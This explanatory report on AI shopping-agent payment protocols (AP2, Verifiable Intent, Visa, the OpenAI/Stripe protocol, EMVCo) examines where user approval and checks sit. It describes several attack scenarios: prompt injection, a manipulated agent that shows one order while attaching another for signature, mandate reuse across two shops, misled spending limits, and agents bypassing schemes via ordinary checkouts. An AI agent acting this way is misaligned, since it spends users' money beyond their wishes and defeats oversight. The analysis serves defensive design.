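3. The agent drafts two closed mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the merchant's signed checkout, and the Payment Mandate contains the amount, the payee and the card. Both also contain the checkout's hash, a short code computed from the whole document. If anyone changes the document, the code no longer matches.
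4. The Trusted Surface displays the mandates. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them and returns them to the agent.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the hash with the current basket and starts the payment.
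7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. Once the payment has gone through, the processor and the merchant each sign a receipt.

If the shop adds 15 euros for express delivery after the user has approved the purchase, the new 135-euro checkout has a different hash from the one the user signed, so the merchant's software must refuse the order. If a dishonest merchant skips this check, the processor should still notice the change, because the Payment Mandate is for 120 euros and contains the old hash. To buy the shoes at 135 euros, the agent would have to return to the Trusted Surface, where the user would see the new total.

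Dynamic linking would also catch the extra 15 euros, but only the hash would catch a switch to size 41 at the same price, because the hash covers everything in the checkout. AP2's sample checkout includes the item, its size, the price, the shipping policy and a 30-day return policy, so a merchant couldn't shorten the return period after approval either.

However, the hash protects a checkout only against later changes. If the agent put size 41 in the basket at step 1, the merchant signs a checkout for size 41, every hash matches, and the shoes arrive two sizes too small. Only the user can catch this, at step 4, if the screen shows enough detail. In the documentation's sample request, for a pet rabbit costing 150 dollars, the screen text gives the merchant's name, the amount and a table with the item's name, quantity, price and total. It includes no delivery date or return terms, and a shoe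 size would appear only if someone had included it in the item's name.

The user also approves the purchase earlier than in a 3DS challenge, because the merchant must have the Checkout Mandate before it completes the order. For the agent's developer, the merchant's request for a mandate marks exactly where the agent should stop.

This signal exists only at merchants that support AP2. A merchant's system that recognizes the protocol but doesn't accept mandates can return an error, and the purchase can then continue through an ordinary checkout. According to the specification, a traditional checkout can often replace the mandates even at merchants that support AP2 when the user is present, since the user approves the finished order either way.

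An issuer, credential provider or merchant can still ask for a 3DS challenge on top of the mandates, so a user may have to approve the same purchase twice. The Trusted Surface has to present the challenge, for instance by sending the user to the banking app.

### Signing limits in advance

When the user will be away, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user confirms this with a fingerprint or similar proof. The user then signs open mandates, which contain the user's limits (called constraints in the specification) and the agent's public key. An open mandate isn't yet tied to any order, so if it didn't include the key, anyone who stole it could use it.

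When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its own private key and presents them together with the open ones. The merchant and the payment firms then check that the purchase fits the limits.

Suppose the user has a race in two weeks and wants one pair of running shoes in size 43, red or blue, as soon as they cost no more than 120 euros. On Sunday, the user signs these limits:

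| Limit | Constraint in the specification | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, either of two product codes | `checkout.line_items` | Merchant |
| Order from one of two shops | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | Merchant |
| At most 120 euros | `payment.amount_range` | Payment firms |
| Payment to one of the same two shops | `payment.allowed_payees` | Payment firms |
| One particular card | `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | Payment firms |
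| Payment within a week | `payment.execution_date` | Payment firms |
| Use only with Sunday's open Checkout Mandate | `payment.reference` | Processor |

On Wednesday night, one of the shops cuts the price of the blue pair to 119 euros, including delivery. The agent signs the closed mandates while the user is asleep, all the checks succeed, and the shop accepts the order. In the morning, the user reads that the shoes will arrive in three weeks, after the race. The purchase met every limit. The user can usually return the shoes but still needs a pair for the race.

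The specification has no constraint for the delivery date; its two checkout constraints cover only the merchant and the items. Anyone can define a new one, such as a latest delivery date, by giving it a name, structure and checking method. A merchant that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, and may then ask for the user's direct approval. This seems the right way to handle outdated merchant software, because the worst outcome with such a constraint would be a missed bargain or a request for the user's approval.

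A merchant can also choose to bring the user back if it is unsure what the user wants, for instance because the request doesn't name a specific product. The merchant may lose the sale by asking.

### What the limits prevent

The items in the checkout must match the mandate exactly. An order for both pairs of shoes would fail, and so would an order for one pair plus socks. In Yan's experiment, a mandate that listed only the flight would have blocked the unrequested lounge pass, even if the traveller was not paying attention, provided the airline had sold the pass as a separate item.

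According to the documentation, prompt injection may lead an agent to choose badly, but the constraints strictly limit the damage. In the shoe example, the worst case for a single order is 120 euros spent on one of two listed pairs from a listed shop. This protects the buyer better than giving the agent a card number would.

It depends on the agent listing the right products. The merchant checks product codes, but the user is more likely to read titles, and the two can differ. In the documentation's sample open mandate, the product code specifies a women's size 9, while the title is just "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". If the approval screen showed only the title, the user would sign without seeing the size.

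Vague requests are harder to turn into limits. For "waterproof boots", the agent would have to list acceptable boots before the user signs, and could not buy a better pair it found later. If it left the items open instead, anything the allowed shops sold for up to 120 euros would pass the checks.

The specification defines the amount range in cents, but one of its examples sets the maximum at 100.50. If one company's software wrote the shoe limit as 12,000 cents and another's read the number as euros, the limit would be a hundred times too high. The specification's fuller examples use cents correctly, and errors like this are common in drafts.

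The merchant is also the only party that has to check the item limits before the purchase, although it gains from the sale. The credential provider sees the amount and the payee, but only a hash of the order. This keeps the user's shopping private from the payment firms, but it also means a bank would lack the information to stop an order for the wrong size. The agent must also show each shop only the parts of the open mandate that the checks require, so the shop that sells the blue pair need not learn which other shop was on the list.

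### An approval before the purchase exists

With open mandates, the user's last act comes before any particular purchase exists. On Sunday, no shop had signed a checkout, and the price, colour and seller were undecided. The user became bound to pay on Wednesday night, when the agent signed and the shop accepted. The language model couldn't pass the user's checkpoint alone, but that checkpoint came three days earlier. The user had approved a range of possible purchases, and the agent bought shoes within that range that arrive too late.

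The merchant still asks for a mandate on Wednesday, so the protocol still marks the moment of commitment, but the agent can now answer the request alone. A developer could make the agent contact the user first if the delivery date looked wrong, but that again relies on the agent's judgement.

AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The documentation's sample mandates last one hour, which might suit a ticket sale, but an agent waiting for a lower price may need days or weeks. A mandate can also cover repeated payments, for example once a month for up to 12 months within a total budget, so a single fingerprint could authorise a year of coffee orders.

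A user who finds other shoes before the agent buys a pair needs to cancel the mandate. The documentation recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, and describes notifications as important even when the agent acts alone. The specification doesn't cover managing mandates through a separate Trusted Surface, such as a bank's app, so the user may have to cancel through the same agent they want to stop.

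### How far the approval is independent of the agent

Under the specification, the agent determines what the user wants and then drafts the mandates for the user to sign. The specification does not define how the agent determines this. If a web page has led the agent to add a fake shop to the list of allowed merchants, the user has to spot it before signing. The experiments on payment prompts suggest that many users would miss it.

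In the documentation's sample approval request, the agent sends the on-screen text and the mandates as separate objects, so a manipulated agent could describe one order on the screen and attach another for signature. The Trusted Surface could prevent this by building the screen from the mandates themselves or by comparing the two. AP2 makes it responsible for displaying the mandates' content, but does not list a comparison among its duties.

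The signature might not come from the user's own key. AP2 offers two ways to make a mandate trustworthy. In the first, an organisation outside the agent issues the user a digital credential, which the Trusted Surface uses to sign. Merchants and payment firms rely on that organisation to ensure that the surface properly asks the user for approval. The same credential works with many agents.

The alternative needs no user credential. The agent's provider signs with its own key, and merchants and payment firms keep a list of the providers they trust. This is easier to launch, but a "user-signed" mandate then means the provider vouches for the user's approval. The provider must prevent the agent from reaching the key or using it without the Trusted Surface, but a merchant can't see whether it does. The sample open mandates in the documentation carry an agent provider's signature. Merchants can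 remove a careless provider from their lists, though probably only after something has gone wrong.

Preventing an open mandate from being used twice also depends partly on the agent. Under the specification, the agent must not present the mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Suppose both shops cut their prices on Wednesday night, and a manipulated agent orders the blue pair from one for 119 euros and the red pair from the other for 115. Each shop sees a valid mandate for one pair and cannot know about the other order. The user gets two pairs for 234 euros, despite signing a limit of 120.

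The credential provider could stop the second payment if it handled both. AP2 allows credential providers, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates but does not require it. It suggests that ordinary code in the agent's software could check each mandate before signing it. The language model could not interfere with that check, but the agent's provider would still control it.

A stronger rule would require credential providers to refuse a second use. This would add little work, since someone already has to keep a running total for mandates with a budget. A second use could still go through if the user had allowed cards held by two credential providers, because neither would necessarily see the other's payment.

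### Mandates and receipts as evidence

Mandates are most useful after something has gone wrong with a purchase. The merchant's receipt records whether the order succeeded, when, and under what order number. The processor's receipt does the same for the payment. Each receipt also contains the hash of the corresponding mandate, so nobody can attach the receipt to a different purchase.

To settle a dispute, someone collects both mandates and both receipts, recomputes the checkout's hash and confirms that everything matches. According to the specification, the records can then serve as evidence of what the user and each other party saw. A card network, for example, would compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the customer's complaint, according to the documentation.

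For the running shoes, the records would support different sides depending on the mistake. If the shop charged 135 euros after the user approved 120, they would support the user. If the agent put size 41 in the basket and the user approved it, they would support the shop. If the shoes arrived after the race, the records would show a purchase within the user's limits. AP2 requires merchants and payment firms to reject purchases outside the limits, so Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) goes a little too far when its headline calls Google "no help" if the agent buys something the user didn't approve. The headline is fair about the records, which document a mistake but don't reverse it.

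Resolving a dispute also requires obtaining the records. The merchant and the shopping agent may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate and its receipt, while the payment firms and the agent may have the payment records. The user isn't listed as a source for either, and may have to ask the agent's provider for evidence against that provider. A bank that receives a complaint about an item in the wrong size has at most the Payment Mandate, which doesn't record sizes. According to the specification, an automated way to fetch the Checkout Mandate would be very useful, but version 0.2 doesn't include one.

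AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the records, how a network should weigh them, or who bears the loss. According to its documentation, the protocol aims to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish their own liability rules. It also does not specify how merchants recognise trustworthy agents or how one agent might pass a mandate to another.

### From announcement to purchases in Gemini

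AP2 secures the approval and the payment, but merchants and agents need another protocol to exchange catalogues, baskets and orders. In January 2026 Google launched one, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), developed with companies such as Shopify, Etsy and Walmart. *Under the Hood*, by Handa and Gupta of Google (2026), describes UCP as compatible with AP2. By early September, 26 sites had adopted UCP, according to *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026). Merchants can use AP2 with other protocols, so this figure doesn't measure AP2 adoption, but it suggests that few shops were then ready to sign checkouts for agents.

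Google announced in May 2026 that it would bring AP2 to its own products in the following months, starting with its personal agent Gemini Spark (Tech Times, *Google's Universal Cart Pushes AI Deeper Into Checkout*, 2026). Users would be able to set brands, products and a spending cap. Business Standard's *Not just Search, Google's AI shift reshapes online shopping experience too* adds that they could set the conditions for a purchase. The AP2 specification has no constraint for brands, so Google would need to define one or let the agent turn a brand into a list of products.

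Google's own assistant, Gemini, began using AP2 to buy things, such as a USB-C charger, in November 2026, according to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, which Newsroom America dates to 17 November. Google is working with Mastercard and Visa on payment tokens for supported cards, with American Express to follow. Users can set a hard spending cap. Gemini is designed to ask for confirmation or pre-approval before it clicks "Buy", and these roughly correspond to closed and open mandates respectively. For routine tasks, such as adding cereal to a grocery basket, users can choose "Always allow".

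It is unclear how much of AP2 this involves. Google lists integrating UCP into Gemini as a later step, and the post doesn't mention mandates or merchants signing checkouts. For now, Gemini may be using AP2 mainly on the payment side, between Google, the card networks and the processors, while ordering through the shops' ordinary websites. On some of those sites, Gemini can't finish the purchase and hands the screen back to the user for the last click. Google attributes this to websites still adapting to personal assistants, so the user gets to check the order at these shops only because the agent can't go further.

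The Google Wallet page for following such purchases looks more like the specification. According to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*, it shows each active task's item, budget, confirmation status, expiry date, delivery address and authorised shops. Most of these correspond to parts of an open mandate. Users can't edit a task and have to cancel it and create a new one, as one would expect of a signed document. They can cancel only in Gemini, not in Wallet.

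The Wallet page is available only to adults in the United States, through the iPhone app or the website. Google Wallet doesn't handle refunds, so a user who receives the wrong charger has to go to the seller or the bank. Google runs both the agent and the wallet, which AP2 permits, and says Gemini works in an isolated virtual machine. Its announcement gives no figures for how many purchases Gemini has made through AP2 or how many merchants check a mandate before accepting an order.

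## Agent payment schemes from Mastercard, Visa, OpenAI with Stripe, and EMVCo

Mastercard and Visa work with Google on Gemini's purchases and also have their own schemes for shopping agents. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, developed another with Stripe. EMVCo, the body responsible for the 3DS specification, has proposed a shared record that card payment firms could consult.

Some parts of these schemes identify the agent, so that a shop can tell a registered shopping agent from a bot that copies prices or tests stolen cards. Other parts record what the user allowed, so that a merchant or payment firm can refuse a purchase that goes beyond it. Only this record can serve as a checkpoint on the purchase, because an agent that orders size 41 boots when the user asked for size 43 is still registered and its signature is still valid.

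### Mastercard: Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent

Agent Pay is Mastercard's scheme for payments by registered agents. The documentation of the Legal Context Protocol, a separate project that summarises several payment schemes, lists four parts. Mastercard registers the agent and gives it credentials. The agent pays with a payment token called an "agentic token". A changing verification code lets the agent enter that token in the ordinary card fields of a checkout, so the shop needs no new software. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop or its security provider can check the signature.

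None of these parts records what the user asked for. Mastercard supplies that record through Verifiable Intent, an open specification that it developed with Google and released on 5 March 2026. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft, version 0.1. It arranges the evidence in up to three signed layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The credential provider, such as a wallet | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
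| The user's approval | The user's device | A finished order and its payment, or limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for a finished order, 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| The agent's purchase, only when the user has set limits | The agent | The finished order for the merchant, and the payment details for the network | About 5 minutes |

Each layer contains the key needed to check the next one. A merchant first checks the credential provider's signature, then uses the device key in that layer to check the user's approval. The approval contains the agent's key, which the merchant uses to check the order. If the user never approved an agent's key, an order signed with it fails this check.

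If the user is present, the agent only forwards documents. In one of Mastercard's examples, the user asks for three tennis balls at $5.99, reviews the final order and signs it, much as they would sign a closed mandate in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

If the user will be away, the agent makes more of the decisions. For example, the user might tell it, "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". If the agent finds a racket for $240 and balls for $20, it signs two documents, one with the finished order for the merchant and one with the payment for the card network. The payment document contains a transaction number that must equal the hash of the order, so the network can tie the payment to that order without seeing what was bought. A total of $310 or an order from another shop would fail the checks, but a children's racket might pass.

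The draft lets software enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but it treats the product's name, brand, colour and size as background information. The user can also restrict the order to listed items, which would catch the wrong size of boots if each size had its own product code. For a looser request, such as the racket, the user depends on the agent's choice.

Long-lasting limits suit an agent that is waiting for a lower price, but they could be a nuisance for quick errands. If 24 hours is a strict minimum, an agent that has to buy concert tickets at noon still holds a usable approval the next morning, and the user would want an easy way to cancel it.

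Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez, presents the record in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026) as proof consumers, merchants and issuers can rely on. When an agent buys alone, the merchant can use the record to decide whether to ask the user for further confirmation. Under the specification, the payment document goes to the network, so the issuer presumably depends on the network to pass on the result. The specification does not cover dispute resolution or compliance with laws such as PSD2.

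The convenience of Agent Pay may also weaken the check, because a shop that accepts agentic tokens through its ordinary card fields can take the payment without software that reads the signed order. Mastercard could still compare the amount and the payee with the user's limits, but the shop would not check the basket against those limits.

### Visa: Intelligent Commerce

Visa Intelligent Commerce links an agent's payment token to a record of the user's instruction. The user enrols each card once. The agent's app collects the card details, Visa issues a token for that agent, and the issuer may verify the user through a one-time code, its own app or a phone call. The user then normally creates a passkey on their device. According to Visa's current documentation, if that step fails, the agent can't submit purchase instructions unless Visa has specifically approved the agent's use without a passkey.

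Even enrolment can distract the user from the purchase. Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from a company that replaces stored card data with tokens, lists what the user sees in order: a choice of verification method, a box for a code, a prompt to create a passkey, the passkey creation step, and "Approve purchase". After four security steps, the user may give little attention to the fifth, the only one about the purchase.

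For each shopping task, the agent sends Visa an instruction. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), which covers a pilot, requires each instruction to include a description, an expiry time and an amount above which the payment should be declined. A preferred merchant and a quantity are optional. In one of the guide's examples, a customer wants black running shoes in size 10.5 for at most 150 dollars. The price limit has its own field, so software can compare it with the payment, but the colour and size have to go into the description.

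Visa's documents differ on when the user approves. In the guide, the customer verifies their identity before the agent has listed any products, and then picks shoes and a card in the agent's interface. The request for the passkey prompt must contain an amount, which at that stage can only be a limit or an estimate. In an illustration on Visa's developer site, the cardholder picks her shoes first, and the agent then asks her to approve the purchase with her passkey. The second sequence protects the user better, because the price and the shop are already known when she approves.

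The strength of the approval may vary too. According to Cybersource, an instruction either takes effect immediately or waits until the cardholder authenticates. Even if it takes effect immediately, the user may already have been asked, because the request must state how and when a verification took place and what the result was. But the 2025 guide makes the passkey data optional in this request, so Visa may sometimes rely on the agent operator's report of the verification.

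Once the customer has chosen, the agent asks Visa for payment credentials for a specific amount and merchant, and Visa compares this request with the customer's instruction. When the merchant later asks for issuer authorisation, Visa compares the merchant's figures with the agent's request. Suppose the customer sets a limit of 150 dollars and the agent requests 139 dollars for a particular merchant. If the merchant tries to charge 154 dollars, the charge does not match the agent's request. If the agent instead requests 160 dollars, the request exceeds the customer's limit. If the agent picks shoes in the wrong size, the payment can still go through because the amounts and the merchant match.

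Comparing merchants is harder than comparing amounts. The agent may know a shop by the name on its website, while the shop's acquirer sends the network its own identifier for the shop. Visa notes that the scheme needs a way to link the name and the identifier. Without one, Visa might block a legitimate purchase or fail to notice that the seller is a different one.

When Visa launched the scheme, PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents 'Intelligent Commerce' Superpowers* reported that users could set dollar limits, preset merchant categories and ask for real-time approval prompts. A real-time prompt for every purchase would come closer than a spending limit to the marker that a developer needs. But an instruction in the 2025 guide has no field for merchant categories, so the pilot may not have included every control Visa announced.

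A user can raise the limit by updating the instruction. The agent's company must then state again when and how it verified the user. If ordinary software controls this part of the request, a web page that manipulates the language model shouldn't be enough to raise the limit.

### Visa: the Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent and is meant to help shops distinguish approved agents from harmful bots. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks each signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that shops don't have to overhaul their checkout pages to use the protocol.

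The network company Cloudflare can run the checks on a shop's behalf. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how it does so for both Visa's protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay:

1. Cloudflare looks up the agent's key in the card network's directory of registered agents.
2. It confirms that the signature has not expired. The sample signature is valid for an hour.
3. It checks that nobody has used the same signature before, which stops a bot from copying a genuine request.
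4. It reads a tag that indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying.
5. It verifies the signature itself.

The agent's software sets the tag to signal to the shop that a purchase is about to begin. A similar signal could bring the user back in time, but this one goes to the shop. A developer who can set the tag reliably already knows when the agent is about to pay and could stop it without the protocol.

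The agent can also tell the merchant who the customer is and, optionally, pass on payment data. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* explains that the agent signs both with the same private key it uses for its requests. The merchant therefore relies on the agent for the customer's identity and payment details, without a signature from the customer's own device. If the agent misunderstood what the customer wanted, it will still sign the wrong purchase request.

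Identification could still help users indirectly, because an issuer has to recognise agents' payments before it can let customers require strong customer authentication for all of them. Visa now makes companies register their tokens under the type "AI agent", which should at least let Visa recognise them. If issuers also received this information, they could offer their customers that choice.

### OpenAI and Stripe: the Agentic Commerce Protocol

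OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, together with a checkout inside ChatGPT. The user pressed a Buy button in the conversation and confirmed the order, the delivery address and the card. ChatGPT sent the order to the merchant, who could either decline it or accept it and charge the card through the merchant's own payment provider.

A delegated payment token limits that charge. OpenAI sends the card details and an allowance to the merchant's payment provider, which returns a token for the merchant to use. In the 2025 specification, the allowance covers one payment and contains these limits:

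| Field | Effect |
|---|---|
| `max_amount` and `currency` | Cap the charge |
| `merchant_id` | Restricts the token to one merchant |
| `checkout_session_id` | Links the token to one order in progress |
| `expires_at` | Sets the time after which the token stops working |

Stripe's version, the Shared Payment Token, is also limited to a particular seller, a maximum amount and a set period. If the user approves boots for 120 euros and OpenAI sets the maximum at that price, the payment provider should refuse a charge of 135 euros, a charge by another shop or a second charge for the same boots. A stolen token would therefore be nearly useless, whereas a stolen card number might work at many shops until the issuer blocked it.

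The token identifies the checkout session but, unlike the hash in an AP2 mandate, does not fix the session's contents, so a merchant could change the size of the boots without invalidating the token. The user must rely on the order that ChatGPT showed and on the merchant to fulfil it.

Under this design, the user's device does not sign anything. The merchant relies on OpenAI to have shown the order and received a genuine click, much as merchants rely on the agent's provider in one version of AP2. The click is well timed because it comes before the merchant accepts the order. It is out of the agent's reach only if OpenAI keeps the language model away from the button.

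OpenAI scaled back the built-in checkout in March 2026 and let merchants use their own. On a merchant's own page, the user is protected only by the order button and whatever check the issuer or the law requires. The protocol can still be used outside ChatGPT, though. TechInformed's *Visa opens one integration for AI agent payments* lists it among four agent protocols that Visa accepts in Intelligent Commerce Connect, a product that gives merchants and developers a single connection to several schemes.

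### EMVCo: a shared record of what the user allowed

A limit on one purchase is easier to enforce than a limit on the total of several. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a user who lets an agent spend up to 300 dollars a month on groceries. If the agent spends 70, 90 and 100 dollars, a fourth purchase of 60 dollars should fail because only 40 dollars are left. But the card still works and the fourth shop has done nothing wrong, so someone has to know about the first three purchases to stop the fourth. Similarly, someone has to notice when an agent uses one AP2 mandate at two shops.

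EMVCo proposed a set of "Intent Services" in a draft framework on 1 September 2026. According to EMVCo, these would let payment participants register, look up and manage a consumer's authorisations before, during and after a transaction. They would complement signed records such as Verifiable Intent, which prove what the user approved. An Intent Service could later show that the agent has already spent the money or that the approval has expired.

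If issuers checked the service before approving a payment, it would become a checkpoint outside the agent's control. It would block the fourth grocery purchase without asking the user. At some shops, though, the user would already be bound by the order.

A shared record might also make it easier to withdraw an approval, because a separate service could mark it as cancelled for everyone without the user relying on the agent. EMVCo describes access for payment participants, so the user might need a bank or wallet to make the change.

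However, unlike the hashed order in AP2, a shared record of people's shopping instructions could reduce privacy by revealing what they plan to buy, how often and how much they are willing to pay. Issuers need to know whether a grocery budget is used up, but they don't need to see the shopping list. EMVCo's draft provides for authorised retrieval of the data, and EMVCo's *Agentic Payments and Digital Payment Credentials* lists privacy among the early topics for its agent payments task force.

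So far EMVCo has published only the draft framework, which gives an overview of the roles and data fields. Public comments closed on 30 September 2026. Adopting Intent Services is voluntary, and EMVCo presents the framework as a foundation for potential specifications. EMVCo may later add ways to identify agents and an indicator that an agent took part in a payment, and it may also change 3DS and payment tokens. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still called the services "proposed" on 2 October.

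### The four questions

This table applies the four questions for a useful checkpoint to the approvals in these schemes. The Trusted Agent Protocol and EMVCo's draft have no row because neither includes a step where the user approves anything.

| Approval | Does it always appear? | Does it come before the commitment? | Does it show what the user is committing to? | Can the agent pass it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
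| Verifiable Intent, user present | Only where the merchant or network uses it | Yes | Yes, the finished order | No, the user's device must sign |
| Verifiable Intent, user away | Once, when the user sets the limits | Yes, by up to 30 days | Only the limits | It can't sign the limits, but it can buy within them |
| Visa, approval before the product choice | Normally once per instruction | Yes | A spending limit and a description | Not if the user needs a passkey |
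| Visa, approval after the product choice | Normally once per purchase | Yes, if the agent has not yet placed the order | The chosen product in the agent's interface, with an amount and a merchant in the payment request | Not if the user needs a passkey |
| ChatGPT's built-in checkout, 2025 version | Yes, for purchases made there | Yes | The order as ChatGPT displays it | Not if the model can't press the button |

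Two of these approvals let the user see a finished order or a chosen product before any outside party has accepted it, but the user relies on the agent's company to display it correctly. When the user is present, Verifiable Intent adds a signature over the order, so a later change would be visible.

An agent can bypass every scheme in the table by buying through an ordinary web page. With a card number saved in the browser, it can pay at a shop that accepts cards without Visa's instruction or Mastercard's signed layers. A bank or card network could close part of this gap by refusing ordinary card payments from agents, but it would first have to tell which payments those are.

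### Announced, piloted and in use

EMVCo's Intent Services exist only as a proposal. Mastercard has published the Verifiable Intent draft and sample code, and in March 2026 Fourez expected to build the system into Agent Pay "in the coming months". Anyone can try the code, but its publication is not evidence that shops check these records.

The developer guide for Visa's agent payment product started as a pilot release in September 2025, and in January 2026 Visa's developer site still described the product as being in development and deployment. The current documentation includes a live environment, which a company may enter only after Visa has approved it in two test environments. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* describes the single-connection product as a pilot with selected partners, including Amazon Web Services and the payment companies Highnote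 and Payabli. Visa expected wider availability during 2026.

Figures for actual purchases are scarce. According to a post on DEV Community, a forum for software developers, agents have completed "hundreds" of payments through Visa, more than 30 partners are building in Visa's test environment, and more than 20 agent platforms are connecting directly. A forum post is weak evidence, but hundreds of payments is plausible for an early scheme.

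*Verifiable Intent*, a post by ATXP, which sells payment tools for agents, reports that Mastercard and the bank Santander completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent in March 2026. The post credits the Verifiable Intent system with making the payment trustworthy, but this is doubtful because Mastercard announced that same month that it had not yet integrated the system into Agent Pay. One payment would show that the connection works, but little about how often an agent buys the wrong thing.

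Many consumers may not yet want AI agents to authorise payments. In a survey that PYMNTS reported in October, 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

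## What a valid mandate signature proves about the user's wishes

Suppose a user asks an agent for boots in size 43, approves a mandate on a phone, and receives size 41. The merchant checks the mandate again and finds every signature valid. A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key approved certain data and that nobody has changed the data since. It proves something about the user's wishes only if three further conditions hold:

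1. The key was the user's to use. If a partner knows the phone's passcode, or the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf, the approval may have come from someone else.
2. The screen showed the data faithfully. If it left out the size, the user has approved a size they never saw.
3. The data stated the user's wishes correctly. If the agent misheard the size, the mandate and the screen may both give 41, and a user who doesn't notice approves the wrong boots.

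Better hardware and more careful software can help with the key and the screen. The third condition is harder to check because the user's instructions to the agent only partly express what they want. If the user won't be present for the purchase, the signed limits also have to include everything that matters to them. For example, if the limits don't include a delivery date, running shoes can meet all of them and still arrive after the race.

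Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, distinguish whether an agent's proposed purchase follows the rules, such as a budget, from whether it is what the user wanted. The first question has a definite answer. They argue that the second can only be estimated, because nobody can observe the user's intention, even afterwards. Later feedback shows only what the user will tolerate. They therefore call the name of Mastercard's Verifiable Intent misleading, although they consider its cryptography sound.

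This argument goes a little too far for precise requests. If the user typed "size 43" and the mandate specifies 41, a simple program with access to both could notice the mismatch. The argument is more convincing for a request such as "waterproof boots", which hundreds of products satisfy and which may leave out the user's dislike of laces.

Bhatia and Neuman suggest reporting separately whether a purchase follows the mandate's rules, as a pass or fail, and whether it matches the user's intention, as an openly uncertain estimate. The agent would need a higher estimate for purchases that are harder to undo, so it would need more confidence to book a non-refundable hotel room than to buy returnable boots. They admit that nobody can calibrate such an estimate properly, since there is no record of true intentions to compare it with. Their short workshop paper contains no experiment.

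In some payments, the signature covers less than the mandate. An agent may pay with a stablecoin, a digital coin meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The mandate can then specify the merchant, the order, the amount and the firm that submits the payment, but the coin's software enforces only what the user's wallet signs. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98.7% of 26,653 sampled payments in one such coin took a route on which anyone holding the signature could have submitted the payment, though this does not mean that anyone stole the money. The paper also shows that a wallet can tie the payment to the order by including the order's terms in the data it signs.

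### Eight requirements, and what secures them

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) analyzes the security of version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). It assumes that nobody can forge a signature, developers follow AP2's cryptographic rules, and no language model runs the Trusted Surface. Even then, eight security requirements have to hold. The table divides each requirement into the part that cryptography secures and the part that depends on how companies build and run the system.

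| Requirement | Secured by cryptography | Dependent on the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful screen and genuine approval | Nothing | Whether the Trusted Surface shows what it signs and records a real approval |
| Identifiable signer | Which key signed | Whether that key belongs to the right person or company |
| Independent checks | Nothing | Whether each firm does its own checks instead of relying on another firm |
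| Link between order, payment and mandates | Any change to the order breaks the link | Whether the firms compare the hashes |
| Enforcement of limits | The limits stay as the user approved them | Whether the merchant and the payment firms apply them |
| Secret keys and genuine settings | Nothing | How companies store keys and verify one another |
| No unauthorised reuse | The expiry date and the limits on reuse stay fixed | Whether someone keeps track of earlier uses |
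| Lasting evidence | Later changes are detectable | Whether someone keeps the records |

Only the link between the order, the payment and the mandates rests almost entirely on cryptography. The cryptography itself depends on the keys staying secret, because a signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one.

A deployment could meet all eight requirements even if the agent misunderstood the user and ordered boots in the wrong size. Aviv and colleagues state that enforcing the limits does not assume that the limits represent what the user intended.

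### What shapes a purchase before the signature

The study's main finding is that AP2's signatures protect mandates and receipts but not the information the agent uses to build a mandate, including product descriptions, messages from the merchant's agent and results from outside software tools. If some of that information misleads the agent, the user may sign a mandate containing a mistake, which every later check then confirms.

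In one scenario, misleading merchant information leads an agent to propose an 80-dollar limit for a camera when the user had set 50. The approval screen shows the higher limit, the user approves it, and nothing is forged. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the Trusted Surface reject any maximum above the user's own limit and state clearly when the mandate allows payment to any shop. To enforce the limit, the Trusted Surface would have to get it directly from the user, because a misled agent might also pass on the wrong figure.

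In another scenario, payment firms accept unsigned risk information from the agent, so a fraudster's agent can persuade them to skip the 3DS challenge. The proposed remedy is to accept such information only if an authorised source, such as the Trusted Surface, has signed it.

Aviv and colleagues divided an AP2 purchase into five phases and compared five architectures, meaning ways of arranging the agents and their tools. The simplest has one shopping agent and one merchant agent. The others add separate tools for each side, teams of agents, a marketplace between the agent and the sellers, or one set of tools that both sides share. The researchers listed 48 threats in five groups:

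| What goes wrong | Threats | Rated high in at least one architecture |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate's meaning departs from the user's intention | 10 | 2 |
| The system attributes an action to the wrong party | 9 | 1 |
| AP2 relies on untrustworthy software or services | 13 | 3 |
| An approval loses its link to the purchase it was for | 9 | 1 |
| The records do not show who was responsible | 7 | 1 |

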